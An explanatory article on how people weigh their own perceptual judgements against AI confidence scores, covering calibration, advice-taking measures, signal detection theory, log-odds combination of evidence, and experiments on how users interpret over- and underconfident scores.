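# How people weigh their own perceptions against numerical AI confidence scores

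## What a person sees and what the AI reports

An AI system that classifies images usually reports an answer with a confidence score, which is an estimate, such as 85%, of how likely the answer is to be right. The user has often looked at the same image and formed a perceptual judgement, a conclusion drawn from looking or listening. Radiologists do this with X-rays, and volunteers in psychology experiments do it with faces or fields of moving dots. When the two answers differ, the person has to decide how much weight to give the score against what they saw. In many experiments, people move towards the AI's answer, but by less than its accuracy warrants. In others, they follow it about as much as they should, or too much.

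A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion to decide whether to biopsy it. The lesion looks harmless to her, but an AI then reports that it is malignant, with 80% confidence. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, put 37 dermatologists in roughly this position. Each marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then move the marker. Among those who knew that the advice came from an AI, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0%. The advice was right 83.3% of the time, so a dermatologist who copied it on every lesion would have scored about nine points higher. In about 70% of cases, the dermatologists moved the marker very little or not at all.

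This result isn't a judgment on dermatology, because the doctors had only a single photograph of each lesion, without the patient, and the AI had trained on images from the same archive as the test images. But the gap between 74% and 83% raises the question behind most of this research, which is whether people give the AI's number the right weight. The answer depends on what that number represents.

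### Where the percentage comes from

The AI in the dermatology study was a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, in this case malignant and benign. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class. Raw scores can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) explains that the class with the largest share becomes the answer and its share becomes the confidence. If a lesion gets a raw score of 2.0 for malignant and 0.6 for benign, the shares are 0.80 and 0.20, and the screen shows "malignant, 80%".

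Softmax output has the mathematical form of a probability distribution but need not match the true probabilities, so answers given with 80% confidence may not be right 80% of the time. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), neural networks are often overconfident. Engineers commonly correct this after training. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by one number, chosen so that the confidence fits a set of cases with known answers. Dividing by 2 would lower the confidence for the lesion above from 80% to 67%. The lesion would still be classified as malignant, because the order of the classes does not change. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that the correction stays reliable on new data that resemble the old, but this does not establish whether it would stay reliable with a different camera or a different population of patients.

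Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often need another way to produce a confidence score, since users of a commercial model cannot inspect its inner workings. The simplest way is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, but the figures it gives tend to be too high. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) instead trained a small separate classifier to predict whether a response was correct, partly from the model's record on similar earlier questions. Two AI systems can therefore show the same 80% score but produce it in quite different ways.

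What users need from all these numbers is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Write *f*(X) for the probability that the program states and Y = 1 for the event that it predicts. A calibrated program then satisfies

P(Y = 1 | *f*(X) = p) = p

for every value p that it can report. Of the answers at 80%, 80% are right. The usual yardstick for departures from this is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more. Imagine 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 80%, and 75% of them are right; the other forty average 95%, and 85% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points. The dermatology classifier had an error of 0.068, about the same, and Vodrahalli and colleagues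 describe it as well calibrated.

To be useful, an AI's confidence scores must distinguish between cases as well as have a low calibration error. Mbacke and colleagues point to a program that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate. If 30% of the lesions in a clinic are malignant, a program that outputs "30%" for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor choose which lesions to biopsy.

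### Right on average, wrong on this lesion

A calibrated classifier is wrong in one of every five cases where it reports 80% confidence. A dermatologist who correctly overrules it in one such case has therefore not shown that it is miscalibrated.

A subtler difficulty is that the 80% describes a group of answers, and the AI may be more accurate on some of them than on others. Suppose that half of the photographs that receive 80% are sharp, and the AI is right on 95% of those, while the other half are blurred and it is right on only 65%. The score is perfectly calibrated over the whole group but off by fifteen points for any single photograph. Someone looking at the photograph has good reason to trust the answer more if it is sharp and less if it is blurred. But sorting the photographs by skin tone or the patient's age would produce different groups with different accuracies, and nothing in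 the data marks one grouping as the correct one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces it back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that, in practice, data can reveal the average for a large group but never the probability for one individual. Two models can disagree widely about individuals and fit the same records equally well.

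An AI's confidence scores may be less accurate in cases where a person disagrees with them than they are overall. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (Han, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' grades with a commercial AI's scores, which run from 0 to 100, on 194 suspicious lesions with laboratory results. The mean score, worked out from the averages in the paper, was about 44, and 45% of the lesions were malignant, so the scores were close to right overall when read as percentages. They were further off where the radiologists disagreed. Sixteen lesions had the radiologists' lowest grade of suspicion but an AI score of 35 or more. Their scores averaged about 58, and seven (44%) were malignant. Another 41 lesions had a higher grade from the radiologists but an AI score under 35. Their scores averaged about 11, and eight (20%) were malignant.

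In both groups, the actual malignancy rate differed from the AI's score in the direction of the radiologists' opinion, although with so few lesions that may be chance. But where the radiologists and the AI disagreed, the lesions the radiologists graded lower were malignant more than twice as often as those they graded higher. A radiologist who ignored the score whenever she disagreed with it would have ranked the more dangerous group as the safer one.

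### The advice-taking experiment

To measure how much weight people give to advice, researchers mostly use the judge-advisor system, which psychologists designed for human advisers. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 students estimate the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them each question again, with their own estimate next to another student's, and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The dermatology study uses the same design, with a classifier as the adviser.

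In the main variant, the advice appears together with the problem. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call this the concurrent design, in contrast to the sequential design, in which people answer first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used the sequential design and 4 the concurrent one, with a few using both. The sequential design is understandably more common, because researchers cannot observe a change of mind without a first answer. But answering first makes people think about the problem on their own, which could alter how they treat the advice. Steyvers and Kumar found mixed evidence on whether answering first leads to better decisions. Some clinical software also uses the concurrent design; *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* describes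 the mammography program that Han and colleagues tested as a concurrent reading aid.

When answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one question, Yaniv asked when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student guesses 1905 and the adviser's estimate is 1830. If the student settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's estimate, so the weight she gives the advice is 0.27. A weight of 0 means that she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the adviser's. With a weight of 0.5, she would have split the difference and answered 1867 or 1868, close to the actual opening in 1869.

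The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and can give extreme values when the two are close, so researchers usually cap it. The same average weight can also result from different behavior. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving three tenths of the way towards the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it outright while the rest ignore it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated people who declined the advice, adopted it outright or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies declining was more common.

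People weigh their own opinion more heavily than equally good or better advice. Experiments with human advisers found this pattern long before anyone ran them with AI, and Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, named it egocentric discounting. Yaniv's students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Equal weighting was a fair standard for the group because a computer picked their advisers at random from fellow students, but it is not a fair standard in every experiment. *Context of advice* stresses that a low weight is discounting only if the advice deserved more. In one experiment, the advice came from a random number generator, so any weight was too much. Researchers dispute why people favour their own opinion. The habit does not seem to depend on the advice coming from a machine. In the dermatology study, half of the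 doctors believed that advice of the same quality came from people, and they revised their answers as rarely as the other half.

### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Many decisions are yes or no, so there is no distance to measure. Counting how often the person's final answer matches the AI's can overstate the AI's influence, because two competent judges will agree most of the time even if neither influences the other. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of cases and an AI on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will give the same answer on 74 cases in 100 before she sees any advice. If they agree on 80 at the end, she has changed her mind on only 6 of the 26 cases on which they differed. Shared mistakes distort the count further. Raees and Papangelis describe a common scoring scheme under which a person who makes the same error as the AI has over-relied on it, even if she made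 that error before seeing the advice.

For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. Many experimenters calculate the same thing and call it the switch rate or switch fraction. It is a better measure than agreement, but it does not show whether people switched as often as they should have.

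People under-rely on AI advice when they give it less weight than its accuracy warrants, and over-rely on it when they give it more. Some researchers call under-reliance disuse or automation neglect, and over-reliance misuse or automation bias. In practice, many studies measure both by counting errors case by case. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, considers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Among these, it defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they did not switch to.

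Guo and colleagues object that this way of counting can mislead researchers about whether people rely on the AI too much or too little. Imagine 100 disagreements on a yes-or-no task, with the AI right in 80 of them. A person who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones switches to the AI's answer in 50 cases, more or less at random, and gets 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones from doing so. She has over-relied on 10 of the AI's 20 mistakes and under-relied on 40 of its 80 correct answers. Both rates are 50%, so she appears to err equally in both directions. But she is right in only 50 cases, and would have been right in 80 if she had always followed the AI. Her problem is under-reliance, so making her more sceptical to protect her from the AI's mistakes would leave her worse off.

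Guo and colleagues therefore compare how often people follow the AI with how often a rational decision-maker would follow it given the same information. They also distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. If the person in the example could sometimes spot a bad answer, the ideal rate would fall below 100 in 100, and part of her loss would come from switching in the wrong cases. The size of the drop would depend on her accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and how much the AI's evidence adds to what she has already seen.

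## How the two sources should be combined

How far a person should move towards an AI's answer depends partly on how well each can tell two kinds of case apart, such as X-rays with and without disease. Accuracy is a poor measure of this ability because it also reflects how readily someone says yes. A radiologist who reports disease on every doubtful X-ray will catch more of it than a cautious colleague, even if both see equally well. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to say yes. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps.

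The theory reduces everything the observer sees and hears to a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. The number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies between occasions because of the fog, the faintness of the sound and noise in the nervous system. Over many occasions, the numbers form two overlapping bell curves, one for when someone is there and one for when no one is. The observer sets a cut-off and says yes to anything above it. Because the curves overlap, every cut-off produces some mistakes. A lower cut-off raises both the hit rate, which is the share of real signals that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of empty occasions that get one.

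Sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Moving the cut-off doesn't change it. Researchers calculate it from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In Landy's worked example, an observer says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal (78%) and on 21 of 60 without one (35%). The z values are 0.78 and −0.39, and d' is the difference between them, 1.17. A d' of 0 means the observer does no better than chance. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) equates a d' of 1 with about 69% correct answers and a d' of 2 with about 84%. These percentages hold when trials with and without a signal are equally common and the cut-off lies halfway between the two curves.

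### Adding the evidence

Suppose half of the X-rays in a set show disease. For one of them, a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 30% and a calibrated AI puts it at 95%. Their evidence is independent, meaning that among patients with the disease, and among those without it, her errors don't help predict the AI's.

The average of the two figures is 62.5%, but the correct answer is about 89%. Her view amounts to odds of 3 to 7 for disease, and the AI's to odds of 19 to 1. With an even base rate, odds from independent evidence multiply, which gives 57 to 7, or about 8 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

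log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

radiologist: ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85

AI: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = +2.94

The unrounded figures add up to 2.10, which converts back to 89%. This is close to the AI's 95% only because 95% is much further from even odds than her 30% is. If she had been 95% sure of the opposite, the two would have cancelled out and the result would have been 50%.

When two independent sources favor the same answer, the combined confidence should be higher than either source's alone. A person who is 60% confident and hears 70% from an independent source should end at 78%, whereas an average of the two could not exceed 70%. Her weight on advice would be about 1.8, so capping the measure at 1 would hide that she used the advice well.

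When log-odds are added, a base rate other than 50% must be counted only once. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, independently of each other. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. Someone who added the log-odds of the two 6.5% estimates would count the rarity of the disease twice and arrive at about 0.5%, which is lower than the probability after one flag.

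To describe how people depart from the correct sum, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put a weight on each part of it:

log-odds of the final answer = b × (what the AI's signal adds) + d × (log-odds of the person's own view)

The correct answer has b = d = 1. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias means that b is larger. In the X-ray example, a radiologist with b = 0.5 and d = 1 would end at 65% instead of 89%. The phrase "what the AI's signal adds" means what it adds to what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues estimated both weights for working radiologists.

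### What a pair could achieve

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for performance over many cases. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), volunteers saw squares of random orange and blue dots and had to name the dominant colour. Each dot had a 52% chance of being that colour. The volunteers had help from an automated aid that was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 3. A volunteer with a d' of 2 would be right 84% of the time alone.

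If the pair adds up the two pieces of evidence with weights w, its joint sensitivity is

d' pair = (w person × d' person + w aid × d' aid) / √(w person² + w aid²)

Adding helps because the signals accumulate in full while the noise partly cancels, as Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, explains. With two equally good sources, the signal doubles but the noise grows only by a factor of √2, so d' rises by about 41%. With unequal sources, the best weights are proportional to each source's d', and the formula becomes

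d' pair = √(d' person² + d' aid²)

If the two sources have sensitivities of 2 and 3, the best combination has a sensitivity of √13, or about 3.6, which means 96% correct. Equal weighting would give 5/√2, or about 3.5. Bartlett and McCarley call the best combination optimal weighting, and their volunteers fell well short of it.

| How the pair decides | d' | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.0 | 84% |
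| Coin flip whenever they disagree | 2.4 | 89% |
| AI alone | 3.0 | 93% |
| Best use of a plain yes or no from the AI | 3.3 | 95% |
| Equal weighting of both ratings | 3.5 | 96% |
| Optimal weighting of both ratings | 3.6 | 96% |

Equal weighting does almost as well as optimal weighting here, but it does worse than the better source alone when the two differ greatly in sensitivity. If a person with a d' of 1 gave her own judgment and the same aid equal weight, their combined d' would be 2.8, which is lower than the aid's alone. Optimal weighting would give 3.2, slightly higher than the aid's alone.

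Optimal weighting and the log-odds sum are the same rule. In this model, the log-odds for a piece of evidence are d' times its distance from the midpoint between the curves, so they already include the weight. For example, a calibrated AI with a d' of 3 reports 95% or more on about 70% of cases, while one with a d' of 0.5 practically never does. A person who sees a calibrated score should therefore add its log-odds in full to their own, without adjusting again for how good the AI is.

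Some aids give only an answer, without a score. The user's best policy is then to shift her own cut-off towards whatever the aid has just said. The more reliable the aid, the larger the shift. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out the calculation and quotes an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for the result:

d' pair ≈ √(d' person² + d' aid² − 0.3 × d' person × d' aid)

If a volunteer's sensitivity (d′) is 2 and the aid's is 3, their combined sensitivity is about 3.3 when the aid gives only its answer. To reach that level, the volunteer should overrule the aid, which is right 93% of the time, only when her own evidence makes her more than 93% sure that it is wrong. Over 1,000 images, she would at first disagree with the aid on about 204 and should overrule it on only about 35, of which she would get about 25 right and 10 wrong. So even a competent person with independent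 evidence should defer to the aid in more than four out of five disagreements. If the aid also shows a confidence score, she can tell which of its answers are less certain, and the pair gets roughly one more answer right per hundred.

These ceilings assume, among other things, that noise is bell-shaped and that the sources are combined in a simple weighted sum. Jones warns that such assumptions are rarely strictly correct. The predictions of rival models also tend to differ little compared with the measurement error in a typical experiment. Few experiments could distinguish a d' of 3.5 from one of 3.6, though the difference between 3.6 and 2.4 would be easier to detect.

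### When both look at the same image

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two sources are independent. If the radiologist and the AI base their opinions on the same X-ray, a shadow that misleads one may well mislead the other. Adding both opinions in full then counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "signal dependence neglect" for the mistake of treating the AI's evidence and one's own as separate when both come partly from the same image.

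Sorkin's report includes a formula for the best possible team when the members' noise is correlated. For two sources with correlation ρ, it reduces to

d' pair² = (d' person² + d' aid² − 2ρ × d' person × d' aid) / (1 − ρ²)

If the person's sensitivity is 2 and the AI's is 3, their joint d' is 3.6 when their evidence is independent. It falls to 3.06 at a correlation of 0.5, barely better than the AI alone, and to 3 at a correlation of two thirds, where the person's judgment adds nothing. The AI's rating should count one and a half times as much as the person's when the evidence is independent, but four times as much at a correlation of 0.5. A person who is less accurate than the AI should therefore give her own view less weight when the two sources overlap.

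Correlation between the two sources should mainly affect how much more confident people become when the sources agree. Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity (d') of 2, the AI has a d' of 3, and their evidence has a correlation of 0.5. If she says 30% and the AI says 95%, the correct combined estimate is 91%, close to the 89% for independent evidence. If she says 70% instead, her agreement should add nothing, and the estimate stays at about 95%, compared with 98% if her evidence were independent.

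Amin and colleagues reach a related result from a model in which the person and the AI each average some of the clues in a common pool. Their overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose the AI is as precise as the person and half of its clues are also hers. Even if she combines the two optimally, the AI adds only a third of the precision that an independent one would. It would add half if she could remove the clues she has already used, but she sees only the AI's overall estimate.

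A person who ignores the overlap can end up worse off with the AI than without it. In the model, this never happens while the overlap is under one half. Above that, a weak AI does harm because the new information it adds is too little to make up for the error from double counting. With an overlap of 0.67, and a person whose own evidence is as precise as her prior knowledge, the AI helps only if it has at least about two thirds of her precision. The harm comes entirely from the way she combines the two, since someone who allowed correctly for the overlap could never lose by seeing the AI's answer.

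Researchers can estimate the correlation between a person's confidence and a machine's from many cases, but not from one. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) estimates it from people's confidence ratings and a machine's scores on a task about original and altered scientific abstracts. Its model assumes that the two kinds of confidence follow a joint normal distribution. A doctor with a new AI tool usually has no such record, so she has to guess how much of the tool's evidence she already has.

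### When the AI deserves little weight

Sometimes a person is right to revise their estimate by less than an AI's stated confidence implies. If the answers an AI gives with 95% confidence are correct only 80% of the time, its evidence should add 1.39 to the log-odds, not 2.94. The radiologist whose own estimate was 30% should then end at 63% instead of 89%. She can do this by giving the stated score a little under half weight, which has the same effect as temperature scaling. But if an engineer has already made that correction, a sceptical user who makes it again will revise too little.

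A weak aid should also have little influence. An aid with a d' of 0.5 is right about 60% of the time and could raise a person's d' from 2 to only 2.06. If it shows calibrated scores, they will stay near 50% and move her very little even when she gives them full weight. A weak aid that gives only a yes or no is the dangerous kind, because its answers look the same as a strong aid's and the user has to discount them herself.

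An aid's yes and no answers may need different discounts. Developers may tune a screening aid to miss very few cases, which causes more false alarms. With a d' of 3 and a hit rate of 98%, the aid would raise a false alarm on 17% of healthy patients. A yes would multiply the odds of disease by about 6, while a no would divide them by about 41. With the same d' and a neutral cut-off, either answer would shift the odds by a factor of 14. Sorkin reports that people can make this kind of allowance for human team-mates, discounting members' votes that payments had pushed towards one answer.

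The person may also have information that the AI lacks. The AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested used only the chest X-ray, whereas radiologists normally also see the patient's history. They give the example of a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while cancer is more likely if there is no cough. Private information can also cancel the AI's evidence. If a radiologist knows that the patient has an old scar exactly where the AI reports disease, the scar alone may explain the score.

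Strong private information can outweigh the AI's evidence even when that evidence should be counted in full. Suppose that, in the set where half of the X-rays show disease, the history and the image together lead a radiologist to put the probability of disease at 2%. An independent 95% from the AI should raise it to 28%. Her weight on advice is then only 0.28, compared with 0.91 for the radiologist who went from 30% to 89%, yet both have added the AI's evidence in full. If missing the disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should order a follow-up at any probability above 9%, so the score should change her decision even though she still thinks disease is unlikely.

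## How people read an AI's confidence score

The calculations for the radiologist assumed that she took the AI's 95% to mean 95%. A real user first has to decide what the number means. If she reads 95% as 80%, or 60% as near certainty, her final estimate will be off even if she combines the two sources perfectly.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early test of whether a displayed score changes what people do. Their 72 online participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own prediction and an AI's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were calibrated.

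Participants who saw no confidence score adopted the AI's prediction about equally often whether the AI was nearly certain or close to guessing. Those who saw scores adopted it more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to adopt it less often when it was below 60%. Although they used the scores largely as intended, their final predictions were not significantly more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%.

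Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores didn't help because people and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was confident, most participants already agreed with it, so their greater willingness to follow it changed few answers. When the AI was unsure, participants were less accurate than it was, so they gained nothing by relying on their own predictions. The overlap problem therefore also occurs in a task without images. The experiment was small, with nine people in each of eight conditions, and could easily have missed a modest gain.

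Later researchers studied how people interpret the score rather than whether they respond to it. They also began to show people wrong scores and track whether people learned to correct for them. But people don't always respond to the score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI, and its confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%. People may rely less on the score when they have another way to judge the answer.

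### What a new user takes 50% and 90% to mean

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how people read the score by removing every other useful cue. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether their judgment was right. Looking at the dots could not help, because the colours always had equal numbers, and neither could always trusting the AI, because it was right half the time.

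The participants had no perceptual judgement worth weighing against the AI's answer, so the experiment tests how people read a confidence score, but not how they would combine it with something they had seen.

Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. In the standard version, scores tended to be above 50% when the AI was right and below 50% when it was wrong. The overconfident version gave higher scores in both cases, and the underconfident version gave lower ones. In the reversed version, a high score meant the AI was probably wrong. The typical scores below are medians calculated from the distributions in the paper.

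| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who used the scores perfectly would have answered correctly about 97% of the time. Participants with the reversed version did worse than chance at first because they assumed a high score meant the AI was likely to be right. Those with the overconfident version accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% in the last ten trials.

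To describe what the participants believed, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which perceived accuracy is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The baseline, b, reflects how far a person trusts the AI whatever its score. The slope, w, reflects how much the score matters to them. Someone who took every number at face value would have a baseline of 0 and a slope of 1. On average, the participants started with a baseline of 0.60 and a slope of 0.69, which gives these readings:

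stated 50%: 0.60 + 0.69 × 0 = 0.60, or about 65%

stated 90%: 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89%

stated 20%: 0.60 + 0.69 × (−1.39) = −0.36, or about 41%

New users interpret high confidence scores almost correctly, but they think the AI is much more accurate than a low score implies. Their estimates of its accuracy match the score at about 87%. Their estimates are higher than the score below that point and slightly lower above it.

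If the radiologist read scores this way, she would take the AI's 95% as 93%. Combined with her own 30%, that would bring her to 86% instead of 89%, so misreading a high score would make little difference. If she ended at 65%, like the radiologist who gave the AI's evidence half weight, most of the shortfall would have to come from how she combined the two sources. This is only a rough guide, because the starting slopes varied widely (standard deviation 1.8) and few individuals may have matched the average line.

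### Learning from the AI's mistakes

In the model, people revise their reading after every trial. They compare the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the accuracy they expected. The difference is the prediction error, and both parts of the line move by a fraction of it:

new b = b + learning rate × error

new w = w + learning rate × error × log-odds of stated confidence

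Suppose a participant with the average starting values sees the overconfident AI give an answer at 90% confidence and get it wrong. She had expected an 89% chance that the answer was right, so her error is −0.89. With the average learning rates for the overconfident AI after a wrong answer (0.46 for the baseline and 0.05 for the slope), her baseline falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and her slope from 0.69 to 0.59. She now reads a stated confidence of 90% as 82%, and 50% as 55%.

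Over 50 trials, these steps led the two groups to read the same number very differently, though both adjusted in the right direction. By the end, the average baseline was −1.9 for the overconfident AI and 2.5 for the underconfident one. A displayed 50% was taken to mean about 13% in the overconfident AI's group and about 92% in the underconfident AI's group.

Participants found it much harder to learn that a high score was a bad sign. With the reversed version, 44% were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. The average accuracy of 69% therefore combines people who had worked out the rule with people who had not. Those who learned it ended with a slope of −2.15, so a higher score lowered their trust. The others ended with a slope of almost exactly zero. They had stopped believing that a high score was good, but they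 ignored the number instead of reversing the rule.

These results probably overstate how quickly people would learn to read a real AI's scores, because the scores in the experiment separated right answers from wrong ones unusually sharply. In the standard version, the same distributions imply that answers displayed at 60% were right about 96% of the time, and answers displayed at 40% were right about 4% of the time. The scores weren't calibrated in the usual sense, and their sharp separation made the task much easier because participants only had to find the score above which the AI was usually right. When a classifier is right on 60% of the answers it scores at 60%, each outcome gives a user much less information, and the user needs many more outcomes to detect a ten-point error.

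Li and Steyvers also note that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or never. A radiologist, for example, may wait weeks for a laboratory result and may never get one for a patient she sends home.

### When the score misleads

Without a series of trials like that, people mostly follow the confidence they see. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI gave its confidence as high, medium or low, so the study doesn't show how people would have read percentages. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study got only about 26% right.

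On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw its advice. On seven puzzles, the AI was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The AI gave its other five answers with medium confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first group of answers calibrated and the second miscalibrated. But even a calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. The gap between 20 points and 2 is therefore better understood as the harm done by a misleading label on a particular case.

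Most of that loss seems to have come from people rejecting good advice. For cases where the AI was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, Fregosi and colleagues compared the odds of rejecting the advice with the odds of accepting it. A ratio above 1 means that rejection was more common. The ratio was 0.54 when the AI expressed high confidence and 6.29 when it expressed low confidence. For participants who began with the right answer and received wrong advice, they calculated a similar ratio, comparing the odds of giving up the answer with the odds of keeping it. It was 0.14 when the AI's confidence was low and 0.46 when it was high. High confidence made people more likely to give up a correct answer, but they still kept it more often than not.

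*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* reports a smaller difference in the same direction. People given wrong advice were right 40% of the time when the AI's confidence was high and 45% when it was low. The test of whether confidence had a different effect for right and wrong advice fell just short of significance, so the result adds little evidence.

Fregosi and colleagues think the participants may have sensed that some labels were misleading, because they rated advice with accurate labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the ratings depended more on the confidence shown, with high-confidence advice scoring 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, so the smaller gap could arise simply because more of the accurately labelled answers came with high confidence. The participants' choices also look like those of people who trusted the label, so they can be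 explained without assuming that anyone noticed the misleading ones.

Two online experiments provide a better test because they varied the AI's calibration over a whole set of answers. Participants guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and without help they were right 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback and had trouble telling when the scores were too high or too low. They accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and rejected more right answers from the underconfident one.

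In the second experiment, participants read a description of the AI as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback on ten practice photographs. Most of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they also distrusted its answers, which were as accurate as before. With the overconfident AI, people rejected correct advice 80% of the time, up from 73%, and they gained no more from the AI than people who had received no warning. The overconfident AI's advice raised accuracy by 8 points, compared with 7 for the underconfident AI and 12.5 for the calibrated one.

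After the warning, participants would have done better to read 80% as about 70% and keep using the AI, which was still more accurate than they were. People in the dot experiment did make corrections like this, but they had 50 rounds of feedback and no opinion of their own to use instead. In the city experiment, anyone who lost faith in the AI could keep their first answer. That may be why a warning about the score led people to neglect the AI's advice.

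Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in themselves drifts towards the AI's stated confidence. A misleading score can therefore affect how much people trust their own perceptions as well as how much they trust the AI.

### When the AI gives no score

Many AI systems give an answer without a confidence score, so users have to guess how sure the system is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on these guesses. In the first, participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. Sometimes the agent was supposedly another person and sometimes a robot, but the researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way.

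The robot got an average rating of 54 and the person 46. The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a computer algorithm, which got 57 against the person's 48. It shrank to 63 against 59 when the agents had to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. In the first experiment, the gap narrowed as people watched more choices.

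The participants also used the agent's behaviour to judge its confidence. Faster choices seemed more confident to them, which makes sense for people but could mislead with software, where the delay may depend on the network or the length of the input. Correct choices also seemed more confident than wrong ones, at 55 against 45. The participants could see the images themselves, so they had probably noticed some of the errors.

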